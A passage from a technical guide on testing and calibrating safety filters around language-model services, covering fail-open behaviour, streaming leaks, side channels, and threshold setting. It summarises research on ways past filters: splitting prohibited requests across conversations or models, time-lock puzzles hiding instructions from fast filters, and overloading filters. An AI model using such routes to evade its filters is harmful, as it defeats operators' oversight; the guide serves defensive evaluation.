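The definition above assumes that a tester can tell from one answer whether it is prohibited. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a user can also ask for acceptable pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Every filter then classifies every item correctly, so the measured miss rate and the residual breach rate may both be zero even though the user ends up with the prohibited result. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that operators should treat filtering as a security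 problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, and not expect a better classifier to solve it.

To measure this kind of harm, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, asked how much closer a series of answers brings the attacker to a prohibited fact. Let p₀ be the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a prohibited question before talking to the model, and p₁ the confidence afterwards. They define the leakage as

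p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

If an attacker's confidence in the answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 1.98 with natural logarithms, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 gives only 0.02. Confidence grows ninefold in both cases, but only the first attacker ends up close to knowing the answer.

Glukhov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. They selected questions that Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, flagged as unsafe, and applied the same filter to the inputs and outputs of the model under attack. A smaller model acted as the attacker and either asked related questions that seemed innocent or used an established jailbreak method. In biology, the innocent-seeming questions leaked about twice as much as the jailbreak, 0.95 compared with 0.43 for one attacking model and 0.59 compared with 0.28 for another. They also triggered the filter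 less often. In chemistry, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the two attacking models. Answering a multiple-choice question correctly is much easier than making a weapon, so the experiment is better evidence that filters miss this kind of leakage than of how dangerous the leakage is.

Limiting the leakage also makes the system less useful to harmless users. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that sometimes returns an empty answer, with a probability that depends on how much the answer could reveal in the worst case. They prove that any mechanism with a guaranteed limit on leakage must lose some usefulness, since a fact that helps an attacker can also help a student.

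The pieces can also come from different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied attackers who give the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weak model that doesn't. One of their tests had 300 tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of them, while neither model alone did better than about 3%.

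The gain was smaller with some other models. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded on 24% of the tasks alone and on 50% with help from Opus. The tasks were synthetic, GPT-4 graded the attempts, and all the models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than how the harm arises. Opus never had to produce anything harmful, and the strong model's operator can't observe the last step because it runs on someone else's computer.

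None of the stages in the invented text service could detect either pattern, because each one processes only one conversation. The operator could add a monitor that examines everything an account has asked over several weeks, and could count breaches per campaign. This would help against a user with one account, but much less against someone who spreads the questions over many accounts or several companies. Without such a monitor, the operator should limit its safety claim to prohibited content that appears within a single conversation.

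### The impossibility theorem

There are also theoretical limits on what a filter can detect in a single request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation, which using more computers does not shorten. The version in the proof dates from 1996. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two large primes. The result is

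r^(2^t) mod n.

In a toy version with r = 2, t = 10 and n = 7 × 11 = 77, squaring r ten times modulo n gives 16. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. Dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a very large t, the maker still finishes quickly. Cryptographers believe, but haven't proved, that everyone else has to do all the squarings.

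The theorem depends on the difference in computing time between the filter and the model. An attacker uses the shortcut to lock a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks like any innocent prompt. The model has time to open the lock and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have time to detect it. If the filter could compute for as long as the model, it could open the lock too, and this proof would no longer work. The gap is a realistic assumption because operators choose filters that use little compute.

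Ball and colleagues also prove two versions of the result that hold against any filter that runs in a practical amount of time, even one slower than the model. In both, the model holds a secret key that lets it read the attacker's hidden instructions. An ordinary user can't give the model such a key, but a malicious supplier who trained the model might be able to.

Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters covers filters that compute for longer than the model does. They show that for every model there is a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones. However, they construct this standard for the proof. An output counts as harmful if it contains a locked puzzle with a harmful solution, and neither the model nor the filter has access to this standard. They acknowledge that an output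 filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. They are more concerned with outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a long business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. A weapon recipe that a user can read and follow is closer to the easy case, because a competent reader can usually recognise it.

The theorem on prompts establishes that a model with this weakness can exist, but not that deployed filters are useless. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct behaves in a contrived way. It searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and follows the result as an instruction. The proof also doesn't measure how many prohibited prompts a filter catches in practice, so the theorem would still hold if the invented service's input filter stopped 80 of 100 prohibited requests each day.

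After the prompt filter, an output filter can examine the recipe once the model has opened the lock and started to write it in plain language. A probe has the further advantage of reading the model's activations after the model has done the heavy computation. The theorem concerns filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't apply to probes, but that doesn't guarantee that probes work.

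Ball and colleagues nevertheless conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. They note that weaknesses that first looked artificial have led to real losses, as in 2016, when an attacker stole over 60 million dollars from a contract on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. This is a good reason not to promise that an input filter will catch every harmful prompt, whoever writes it. The theorem does not rule out the much weaker claim that a filter has a measured miss rate against a stated adversary.

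Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for such a limit by putting several kinds of filter around a range of existing language models and giving the filters more and more computation. The rate of harmful output fell at first, then levelled off above zero. They interpret the remainder as a floor that such filters can't get below.

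The evidence for a floor is weak, because the experiment used keywords to decide which outputs were harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues show how errors of this kind affect a result. If α is the true breach rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of breaches that the grader recognises) × α + (share of harmless outputs that it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

With a perfect filter, α is zero and only the second term remains. A keyword list that wrongly counts 2% of harmless answers would therefore produce a floor of 2% even if no harmful answer got through.

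## Finding the failures that filters themselves introduce

A filter can stop most prohibited items and still create new problems for a service. The filter may crash while the service is waiting for a verdict, its verdicts may depend on private data, or someone may be able to make it block other people's requests. A test that only counts missed items won't find these failures, so the analyst has to look for them separately.

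The analyst takes the filters on the map one at a time, imagines the same service without that filter, and asks what new harm becomes possible because it exists. These questions cover the best-known cases:

- What does the service do if the filter gives no verdict, or gives it late?
- What can the user see before the verdict arrives?
- Does the filter read the same input as the model?
- Can the service's own code misread a verdict?
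- Does the verdict depend on data that the user has no right to see?
- What can someone learn from a refusal?
- Can anyone make the filter block another person?
- What does the service do after a verdict, and what does that make possible?

For each new harm, the analyst records the cause, how the operator would notice it, and a remedy with its cost. The operator should then deliberately cause the failure in a test copy of the service, because a component's configuration may not match its documentation.

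### Errors and timeouts

A filter can lose its network connection or run out of capacity. A service *fails open* if it then lets through more than the operator intended, and *fails closed* if it blocks more than intended. A drifting threshold or corrupted calibration data can have the same effects without raising an error.

Microsoft's filters for its Azure OpenAI service fail open. As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that if the filters are down or too slow, a request "still completes without content filtering". The calling program receives the text and the usual status code for success. The only sign that filtering failed is an error entry in the filter results, which Microsoft advises developers to check for. A developer who doesn't check for it can't tell whether the filters examined the text.

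Filters can have different defaults for handling errors even on the same gateway, the software that passes an application's requests to language models. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a filter that fails open by default and has 30 seconds to respond. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes one that fails closed by default if the gateway can't reach it. A third filter, from Fiddler, fails closed if the gateway can't reach it but open if one of its internal checks doesn't finish, so the map needs an entry for each kind of error. TrueFoundry, which sells another gateway, lets operators choose whether a filter that blocks violations should also block when it has an error.

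A short calculation helps to compare the two choices. Suppose a filter with miss rate m and false-positive rate f gives no verdict on a share u of all requests. Then

- failing open raises the miss rate to u + (1 − u)m;
- failing closed raises the false-positive rate to u + (1 − u)f.

The invented text service's input filter has m = 20% and f = 0.5%. If it times out on 1% of requests, failing open raises its miss rate only to 20.8%. Failing closed triples its false-positive rate to about 1.5%, blocking roughly 10,000 more harmless requests each day.

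The calculation that makes failing open look much better assumes that timeouts are no more common for prohibited requests than for others. While the filter is down, it misses every prohibited request, and an attacker who notices an outage, or can cause one, will send requests then. Heavy traffic can also cause outages. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's blog post, warns that teams often give filters only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the filters fail first in a traffic spike. The post recommends load tests with the filters switched on. Preventing these outages takes more filter capacity, which costs money and sits idle most of the time.

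For content that could do severe harm, the operator should probably accept the refusals and fail closed. LangWatch, a vendor, does this by default and states in its documentation that a check that can't complete "is not a pass". For milder content, the operator could fail open and scan the answers later, which at least shows how many breaches occurred.

A third option in a cascade is to send everything to the second filter if the first one fails. Anthropic's probe normally escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so its second-stage classifier would receive about 18 times its usual load and might fail too. An operator who chooses this option needs spare capacity in the second stage or a rule for which requests to refuse.

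### Text that the user sees too early

The way a service streams an answer determines how much the user can read before the filter's verdict. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes. By default, the service holds the text in a buffer, checks it and releases it in chunks. In the asynchronous mode, the user sees each token at once, and a warning follows within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is more than 150 English words, enough for a short set of instructions. Microsoft tells developers who choose this mode to remove the offending text from the screen afterwards, but the user may already have copied it.

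The operator can find text that reached the user before the filter blocked it by recording when each piece is delivered and when the filter gives its verdict. In logs that record only verdicts, the whole answer would appear as blocked. When a LangWatch filter blocks a streamed answer, the caller keeps the chunks it already has, and the stream closes with the usual end marker and no error message, so the receiving program could easily treat the fragment as a complete answer.

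Buffering is the standard remedy, but it makes users wait. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes it as the default on Amazon's Bedrock service and says that it adds delay. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* notes that small buffers allow quicker rejection but need more calls to the filter. A 600-token answer needs 12 calls with a buffer of 50 tokens and 3 with a buffer of 200. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the larger buffer makes the user wait at least four seconds for any text. OpenAI's method of pausing the text only after a classifier fires avoids most of this delay, but it depends on the classifier firing in time.

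### Filters that read a different input

A filter's result applies only to the text it checked, which may be less than the model received. Operators sometimes choose this because their own instructions mention prohibited topics and may otherwise trigger the filter. AWS's *Use your guardrail with inference operations to evaluate user input* explains how to have the filter evaluate only selected parts of the input.

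In other cases the gap comes from a default setting. In agentgateway's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the request filter reads the operator's instructions and ordinary messages, but reads tool calls (the model's exchanges with other programs) only if the operator changes a setting. Microsoft's filter for malicious instructions hidden in documents works only if the developer marks them as documents in the request. A developer who pastes a document into an ordinary message doesn't get this protection, even with the filter installed.

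This mismatch causes no error, and the filter's measured miss rate may remain very low because all the test items are in the part of the input it scans. The operator can also find this gap with the harmless-phrase test that checks the map, by putting the phrase into each part of the input in turn, including earlier messages, retrieved documents, tool results and uploaded files. If the phrase passes in one of these parts, the filter isn't scanning that part.

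The remedy is to run the filter last, on exactly the text the model will receive. This takes more compute, because the full input can be many times longer than the user's message. It will also raise the false-positive rate if the extra material contains alarming but harmless words, so the operator has to measure the filter's operating point again.

### Verdicts that the service cannot read

Many filters are language models that write their verdicts as text, and the service's code has to parse that text to find out whether to block. If the filter writes a paragraph where the code expects a single field, the service has no usable verdict.

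Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, found that such failures were very common in one experimental pipeline. Its three stages used the language model GLM-5.2 to decide a case, audit the decision and handle escalated problems. The 60 cases came from complaints to a US consumer finance regulator. Each case had four versions, one clean and three with shortened, incomplete or contradictory evidence, which gave 240 groups of three outputs. In 143 of these groups, the main failure was that at least one output didn't parse.

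Parsing failed more often in the clean groups (40 of 60, or 67%) than in the damaged ones (103 of 180, or 57%), so the damaged evidence doesn't explain this result. Depending on the stage, only 42% to 52% of outputs in clean conditions were valid. The experiment shows that format errors can outnumber every other kind of failure. However, it used one model and one run, and none of its stages was a safety filter, so it gives no reason to expect a well-built filter to fail this often.

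A valid format also doesn't guarantee a useful verdict. With shortened evidence, 85% of the decision stage's outputs parsed, but none met Rahman's criterion for success. The audit stage detected the damage in all 141 of its readable outputs on damaged evidence, yet the escalation stage recovered in none of its 112. These scores rely on the model's own statements rather than human judges. Still, a safety monitor can have the same weakness if it reports a problem to a component that can't fix it.

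An operator can prevent most parsing errors by restricting the filter's output to a fixed set of verdicts. But a filter limited to "pass" and "block" may guess when it would otherwise have produced unreadable output, so the operator loses that warning of a problem. Adding a third verdict, "unsure", preserves the warning but requires another component to handle those items. The service should treat any verdict that still doesn't parse as a filter error, and fail open or closed as it does for other filter errors.

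The opposite mistake is to treat a refusal as an answer. A program that summarises documents might store "I cannot help with that" as the summary. Pydantic, which makes a toolkit for building AI applications, offers an option that turns every filtered response into an explicit error, even if it contains partial text or a polite refusal. Developers then have to write code to handle the error, or their application will stop.

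### Private data behind a verdict

Some filters check text against data that users must not see, and their decisions can reveal that data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. Developers add them to protect privacy, but if a filter blocks a text only when it is in the training data, every block confirms that the text is there. The researchers could determine almost perfectly whether a given text was in the data. They used this to find the cutoff date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They also recovered private cryptographic keys from the training data of a public language model, and showed that this can work even for keys the model hasn't memorised. Training a model to memorise less therefore doesn't prevent the leak, because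 the filter still has access to the data.

The other kind of leak comes from filters that pool requests across users to catch an attacker who spreads attempts over many accounts. The filter's decision on one user's request then depends partly on what other users have asked, and Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this to learn about those users' requests. A model without such a filter processes each request separately and cannot leak one user's requests to another.

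An operator can test for both leaks by running two copies of the service that differ in one private item, such as a training document or another user's request. If the two copies return different verdicts on the same question, an outsider could learn something about that item.

To stop the second leak, the operator can send the pooled signals to human investigators without letting them change live verdicts, but this gives an attacker with many accounts more time before anyone intervenes. For the first leak, the operator can remove keys and personal details from the training data, so that a block reveals little. This takes work and can itself create a leak. Debenedetti and colleagues found that removing duplicates before training can invalidate *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a model depends on any one record. The guarantee assumes that adding one record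 leaves the others unchanged, but when duplicates are removed, adding a record can cause others to be deleted.

### How much a refusal should explain

Even a filter that uses no private data reveals information when it blocks something. Azure's filters return one signal for a blocked request and another for a blocked answer, and they can report the category of harm. This information helps developers find faults, but it helps adaptive adversaries in the same way.

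Vague refusals don't tell harmless users what went wrong. Yoshioka (2025) reported on Microsoft's support forum that a model on Azure refused one spelling of *dorayaki*, a Japanese sweet, and accepted another. The refusal gave no reason and continued after he had switched off all the content filters, so he couldn't tell which stage was responsible. In *Azure OpenAI content filter 400 errors*, another post on the forum, the developer of a vaccine information service said a filter blocked people who asked whether a claim about autism was true. The application received only a general error code and started a fallback procedure that the developer hadn't expected. Nobody has verified these reports, but they illustrate how false positives appear to the people affected.

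A reasonable compromise is to tell the user which part of the policy the filter applied, but not the filter's score or its place in the pipeline. An attacker learns little from the category, since someone who wants a weapon recipe already knows which rule it breaks, but someone who asked about a sweet may not know why the request was blocked. A score is more dangerous because it shows an attacker whether each new attempt comes closer to passing. Withholding the score and the filter's position slows attacks but doesn't prevent them, and it makes genuine faults harder to diagnose.

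Users also need a way to appeal. In *Azure OpenAI API content filtering problems*, a customer reported in 2026 that Microsoft had turned down a request for modified filters with the one-word reason "Unmanaged". The invented service turns away roughly 18,000 harmless requests a day. If users appealed 1% of those refusals and each appeal took five minutes to review properly, reviewers would spend 15 hours a day on them. Attackers can appeal too, so the reviewer's reply should give no more detail about the filter than the original refusal did.

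### False positives that someone else provokes

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) showed that attackers can lock out legitimate users by provoking false positives. In one test, the attack made Meta's Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of harmless requests. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to availability under attack.

Such an attacker needs some influence over the victim's requests or over the filter's training, and the operator can protect both. Software often adds standing text to what a user types. The operator can store an approved copy of this text and check for changes. Before releasing each model update, the operator can also rerun a fixed set of harmless requests. Both checks take few resources, but they don't cover text that customers add in their own applications.

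For those customers, the useful sign is a sudden rise in blocks for one application while the rate elsewhere stays the same. The service could then score the user's own words separately from the added text and send the request to a human or a slower filter if the two results disagree. It shouldn't pass the request just because the user's words look safe, since the harmful part might be in the added text. Automatic suspension makes the damage worse because a victim with enough false flags loses access altogether. A human check before suspension prevents this but gives real attackers more time.

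Failing closed creates a similar opportunity, because an attacker who overloads the filter can stop the whole service. A hospital that relies on the service may suffer more from an outage than from a brief period without one filter. The hospital should have a fallback that doesn't depend on the filter, such as a fixed page of emergency information.

### Tracing what happens after a safety response

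So far the analyst has examined each filter separately, but the response to one failure can also make another possible. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in industrial plants, where attackers may use office computers to reach the machinery. Security analysts usually model such an attack as a series of steps ending in a physical fault, but *Safety Graph* also models how operators respond to that fault.

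The method combines three kinds of diagram. An attack graph shows what an attacker can do from each position, a fault tree shows how one fault leads to another, and an event tree shows the safety checks that follow a fault. All three use the same list of facts about the plant, such as "the workstation is online". Each attack step, fault or check can happen only under certain conditions, and changes some of these facts when it does. A planning program then searches for a sequence of these events that leads from the attacker's starting position to a disaster.

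The researchers applied the method to a simulated chemical plant with 32 possible faults and about 190 safety checks. Using just the attack graph and the fault tree, the program found a way to disturb the reactor's pressure. It found a way to rupture the reactor only when the safety checks were included. After a pressure fault, the written procedure has an operator inspect the controller's program from an engineering workstation, which is normally offline. The inspection brings the workstation online, and the attacker can then take it over and rupture the reactor. This attack path is blocked if the operator skips the inspection or isolates the workstation during it. The researchers also carried out each step on their test bench to confirm that it worked.

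An analyst can apply the same idea to a generation pipeline by treating a filter's verdict as a change in the service's state. For example, when the invented service blocks an answer, many users will send the request again. These repeated requests add to the load on the input filter, which fails open when it times out, so one filter's blocks can cause another to let requests through unchecked. A diagram that treats every block as an endpoint omits this path. The operator could prevent this by limiting repeated requests, though that would inconvenience users who have a good reason to try again. The analyst also needs to treat a switch to a fallback model as a change in state, since that model has its own miss rate and may have different filters.

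The search for a safe or unsafe answer is harder to apply to a generation pipeline. Podder and colleagues assume that checks follow a written procedure with fixed outcomes, but a safety filter may block one request and pass another that means the same thing. Their program determines only whether a path to a breach exists. In a pipeline where every stage sometimes misses, such a path almost always exists, so the analyst still has to find out how likely it is. The method also covers only known vulnerabilities and one fixed configuration, so the operator would have to repeat the analysis after each change of model or filter. The program could find the dangerous inspection only because someone had recorded that it brings the workstation online.

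## Calibrating a filter, setting its threshold and keeping it valid

The probability of a breach depends partly on each filter's miss rate, which a benchmark score doesn't give. To find a filter's error rates in a particular service, the analyst has to distinguish between its ranking, its calibration and its operating point.

### Ranking, calibration and the operating point

*Ranking* is how reliably a filter gives prohibited items higher scores than harmless ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen prohibited item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

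*Calibration* is the agreement between a filter's stated probability of harm and the observed frequency of harm. If a filter is well calibrated, about 80% of the items to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are prohibited. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort N test items into bins by the filter's confidence in its verdict and calculate

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

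where |B_m| is the number of items in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of correct verdicts in that bin, and conf(B_m) is the average confidence. Suppose a filter gives 600 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, of which 85% are right, and 400 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 65% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%.

The operating point determines which requests the service blocks, and neither calibration nor ranking ability determines the operating point. A filter that gives every item the average rate of harm in the test set is perfectly calibrated on that set but can't rank anything. If a developer divides all of a good filter's scores by ten, the AUROC stays the same, but the change ruins the filter's calibration, and with a threshold of 0.5 it will never flag anything.

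Real filters show the same mismatches. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open safety filters, including the paper's own LLaDA-Guard. The largest version of Qwen3Guard had the best average ranking, but the paper reports a calibration error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, compared with 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard. The smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma ranked one set of model answers well, scoring 91 out of 100 on a measure of ranking, but the standard threshold of 0.5 did not suit it. At that threshold, it scored only 26 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items flagged.

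A filter with a good AUROC can also fail almost completely at a strict threshold. Suppose every prohibited item scores higher than 92% of harmless items but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, yet a threshold that flags 5% of harmless items catches no prohibited items, while one that flags 8% catches them all. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found very similar cases in detectors that read a guarded model's internal signals. With Llama 3, one detector had an AUROC of 0.918 against one family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them when its false-positive rate was limited to at most 5%. With Llama 2, the same detector caught 11.4% of the same family when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%.

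At a stricter budget of 1%, none of the four internal detectors tested caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across twelve families, although average AUROC reached 0.962. An operator who chooses a filter by AUROC may therefore pick one that misses a whole family of attacks.

### What a flag means when harm is rare

The invented service's input filter flags 80 prohibited and about 5,000 harmless requests a day, so only 1.6% of its flags are right. In general, if a filter catches a share s of prohibited items and flags a share f of harmless ones, and a share π of all items is prohibited, then

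share of flags that are right = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)].

Here s = 0.8, f = 0.005 and π = 0.0001, so the filter flags prohibited items at s/f = 160 times the rate of harmless ones. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines tools that predict violent crime, derives the ratio a tool needs for half of its flags to be right. The ratio must be 99 when 1% of cases are true ones, and 9,999 when one in 10,000 are, as here. With its present miss rate, the input filter could reach 9,999 only if it flagged no more than 0.008% of harmless requests, about one sixtieth of its current rate.

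The filter can still be good even though most of its flags are wrong, but these errors limit what the operator should do with a flag. If the operator closed an account after every flag, it would act on about 62 harmless requests for each prohibited one.

The rarity of harm also changes what a score means. Suppose a developer calibrates a filter on a test set in which half the items are prohibited, and a request scores 0.9. In the test set, the odds that such a request is prohibited are 9 to 1. In the service, where the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, they fall to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. With the same calibration, a request would need to score 0.9999 to be as likely prohibited as harmless.

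The calculation assumes that scores within each class have the same distribution in the test set and the service, which is rarely quite true. The calculation also changes within a cascade. Of the roughly 5,080 requests that the input filter flags, 80 are prohibited, so if a second filter examined only those requests, a balanced score of 0.9 would mean about a 13% probability that a request is prohibited. Even this is probably too high, because the harmless requests that reach the second filter are the ones that resembled prohibited requests closely enough for the first to flag them. The operator should calibrate a second-stage filter on escalated items, not on ordinary traffic.

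For the same reason, a low calibration error means little unless the developer also reports the data used to measure it. A filter that gave every request in the service a 0% probability of harm would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.01%, even though it would block no requests.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) compares three ways to set a threshold. The first uses the level of risk the operator can accept as the threshold, without any experiment. The paper calls this policy naive because it assumes exact calibration and leaves no margin for a small sample. The second picks a threshold that meets the risk limit on the calibration data, and the third requires a statistical test to certify the threshold, with a 10% error level. The study defines risk as the share of passed items that should have been blocked. A 5% limit on this share would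 be useless for the invented service, which would easily meet it with no filter.

### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) provided the first systematic evidence about calibration in this field in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine guard models, which are safety filters built from language models, on 12 public benchmarks. The models included three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of Aegis-Guard, and WildGuard. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error for requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for answers, at 11.4%.

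The errors came largely from overconfidence. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, including many wrong ones. Calibration was worse on requests that attackers had altered to get past safeguards. On these, WildGuard had the best F1 score of the group, 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%, so its confidence was a poor guide to which verdicts were right.

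Liu and colleagues then tried repairs that don't require retraining. *Temperature scaling* divides the filter's log-odds of harm, z, by a constant T before turning them into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)).

When z = 4, the filter outputs a 98% probability of harm, and setting T = 2 lowers this to 88%. T is normally chosen to fit a labelled validation set. Temperature scaling reduced the average error on answers for eight of the nine models, but usually by only a few percentage points. Llama Guard's error fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, for instance, while MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

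*Contextual calibration* needs no labelled data. The operator gives the filter an empty input, records how far its output favours safe or unsafe, and corrects later verdicts by that amount. The original Llama Guard gave a blank space a 75.5% probability of being safe, so after the correction a request needs more than 75.5% to count as safe. The method reduced the average error on requests for five of the six models, though for some by less than one point. It raised WildGuard's error on requests from 14.4% to 24.1%, and nearly tripled MD-Judge's error on answers, to 33.3%. No repair brought any model's average error below 14% for requests or 11% for answers.

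Neither result should discourage an operator whose filter only blocks or passes items. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, so the filter blocks the same items if the operator adjusts the threshold to match. Calibration matters when another component uses the probability itself, such as when a cascade averages two filters' scores or sends uncertain cases to a person.

The models that Liu and colleagues tested are now old, but the problem hasn't disappeared. In 2026, Lek and colleagues found an error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, which is large for one of the strongest filters available. They used different benchmarks from Liu and colleagues, so the figure doesn't measure progress since 2024.

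ResponseGuard, a filter for answers that may include images, did much better. Na (2026) built it to output a probability of harm directly and, in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared it with a filter that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. ResponseGuard's calibration error was 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Of the reasoning filter's scores, 99.8% were zero or one, which leaves the operator almost no choice of threshold. If 3% of harmless answers score exactly one, for example, a threshold of one flags all of them, and any higher threshold flags nothing. Na reports that when false positives were limited to 1%, the reasoning filter kept only about a tenth of its recall.

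Reasoning may not be the only cause, because the two filters also use different underlying models and training objectives. The reasoning filter still had a small advantage on requests, mostly on images. But its benchmark accuracy would be very misleading for an operator who needs a strict threshold.

ResponseGuard's confidence was useful for deciding which cases to refer for further review. When Na set aside the half of cases where it was least confident, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% on the rest. An operator would need a person or another system to examine the half set aside, although ordinary traffic probably contains a smaller share of hard cases than a benchmark does.

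Although well calibrated, the same filter wasn't suitable for every use. Na also ran it after each sentence of an answer, stopping the answer as soon as the probability of harm reached 0.5. This stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. The operator of any streaming filter has to set the threshold on the highest score in each answer.

### Setting the threshold

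Operators usually set a threshold from harmless items, because they have plenty of them. The first decision is how many the filter may flag. For the invented input filter the budget is 0.5%, or about 5,000 requests a day, and stating it as a number of requests makes the cost easier to judge. (How to divide a budget among several stages is a separate problem, for a later section.)

The operator then draws two random samples of recent requests, say 10,000 each, and keeps both apart from the data used to train the filter. It uses one sample to choose the threshold and the other to check it. Each sample will contain about one prohibited request, and reviewers need to read only the few hundred highest-scoring requests to find any prohibited ones that could affect the result. After removing those, the operator sets the threshold to the lowest score t for which at most 50 of the harmless requests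 score t or more.

A small test set can make it impossible to match a target false-positive rate exactly, because the rate measured on n harmless items must be a multiple of 1/n. *BioFirewall* (2026) encountered this limit when testing a filter for genetic sequences on 362 harmless sequences. The filter could flag three (0.83%) or four (1.1%), but not exactly 1%. With 100 harmless items and a maximum rate of 0.5%, a filter could not flag any of them.

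The second sample shows how much chance may have affected the choice. If the filter flags 50 of its 10,000 harmless items, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.37% to 0.66%, or 3,700 to 6,600 false flags in a million harmless requests a day. Published rates often come from much smaller samples. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, trained a filter on legal and compliance questions that contain alarming words, and reduced its false-positive rate from 35.71% to 0.42%. The improvement is real, but the 0.42% represents one flag among 238 harmless questions, and the upper end of its 95% interval is 2.3%.

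There is also a guarantee that needs no second sample. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that if an operator sets a threshold for a budget q on m independent harmless items, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true false-positive rate is at most

q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this adds 1.36 percentage points, so a filter set to 0.5% is guaranteed only to stay within 1.86%. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every possible threshold at once. If the operator has enough data for a second sample, the check on that sample is much more informative.

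### Other harmless users

These intervals apply only to the population sampled, and the differences between populations are often much larger than the effect of chance. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on the model it was reading. The thresholds were set using only 200 instructions, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. On a second set of real prompts, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

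The original threshold flagged almost a quarter of real users' prompts, partly because some detectors had used the curated collection it was set on as examples of harmless text. Prompts from that collection therefore received unusually low scores. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-positive rate back near 5%, but the average share of attacks caught on Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57%.

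Real traffic from one service doesn't fully represent another either. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of 10,000 real prompts flagged between 2% and 3.6% of another. New tasks can raise the rate more. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested an AI-agent filter that compares texts for similarity. Its threshold produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. When the models answered new kinds of legitimate requests, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. Chance can't explain these increases, since zero flags in 192 is very unlikely if the true rate is much above 2%.

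The operator should check the threshold on each group of harmless users that it named before testing. If the filter wrongly flags one group much more often than the others, the operator could raise the threshold for everyone, but the filter would then miss more harmful content. Setting a separate threshold for each interface or product avoids raising it everywhere, though attackers will prefer whichever is most permissive.

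### Measuring what the threshold misses

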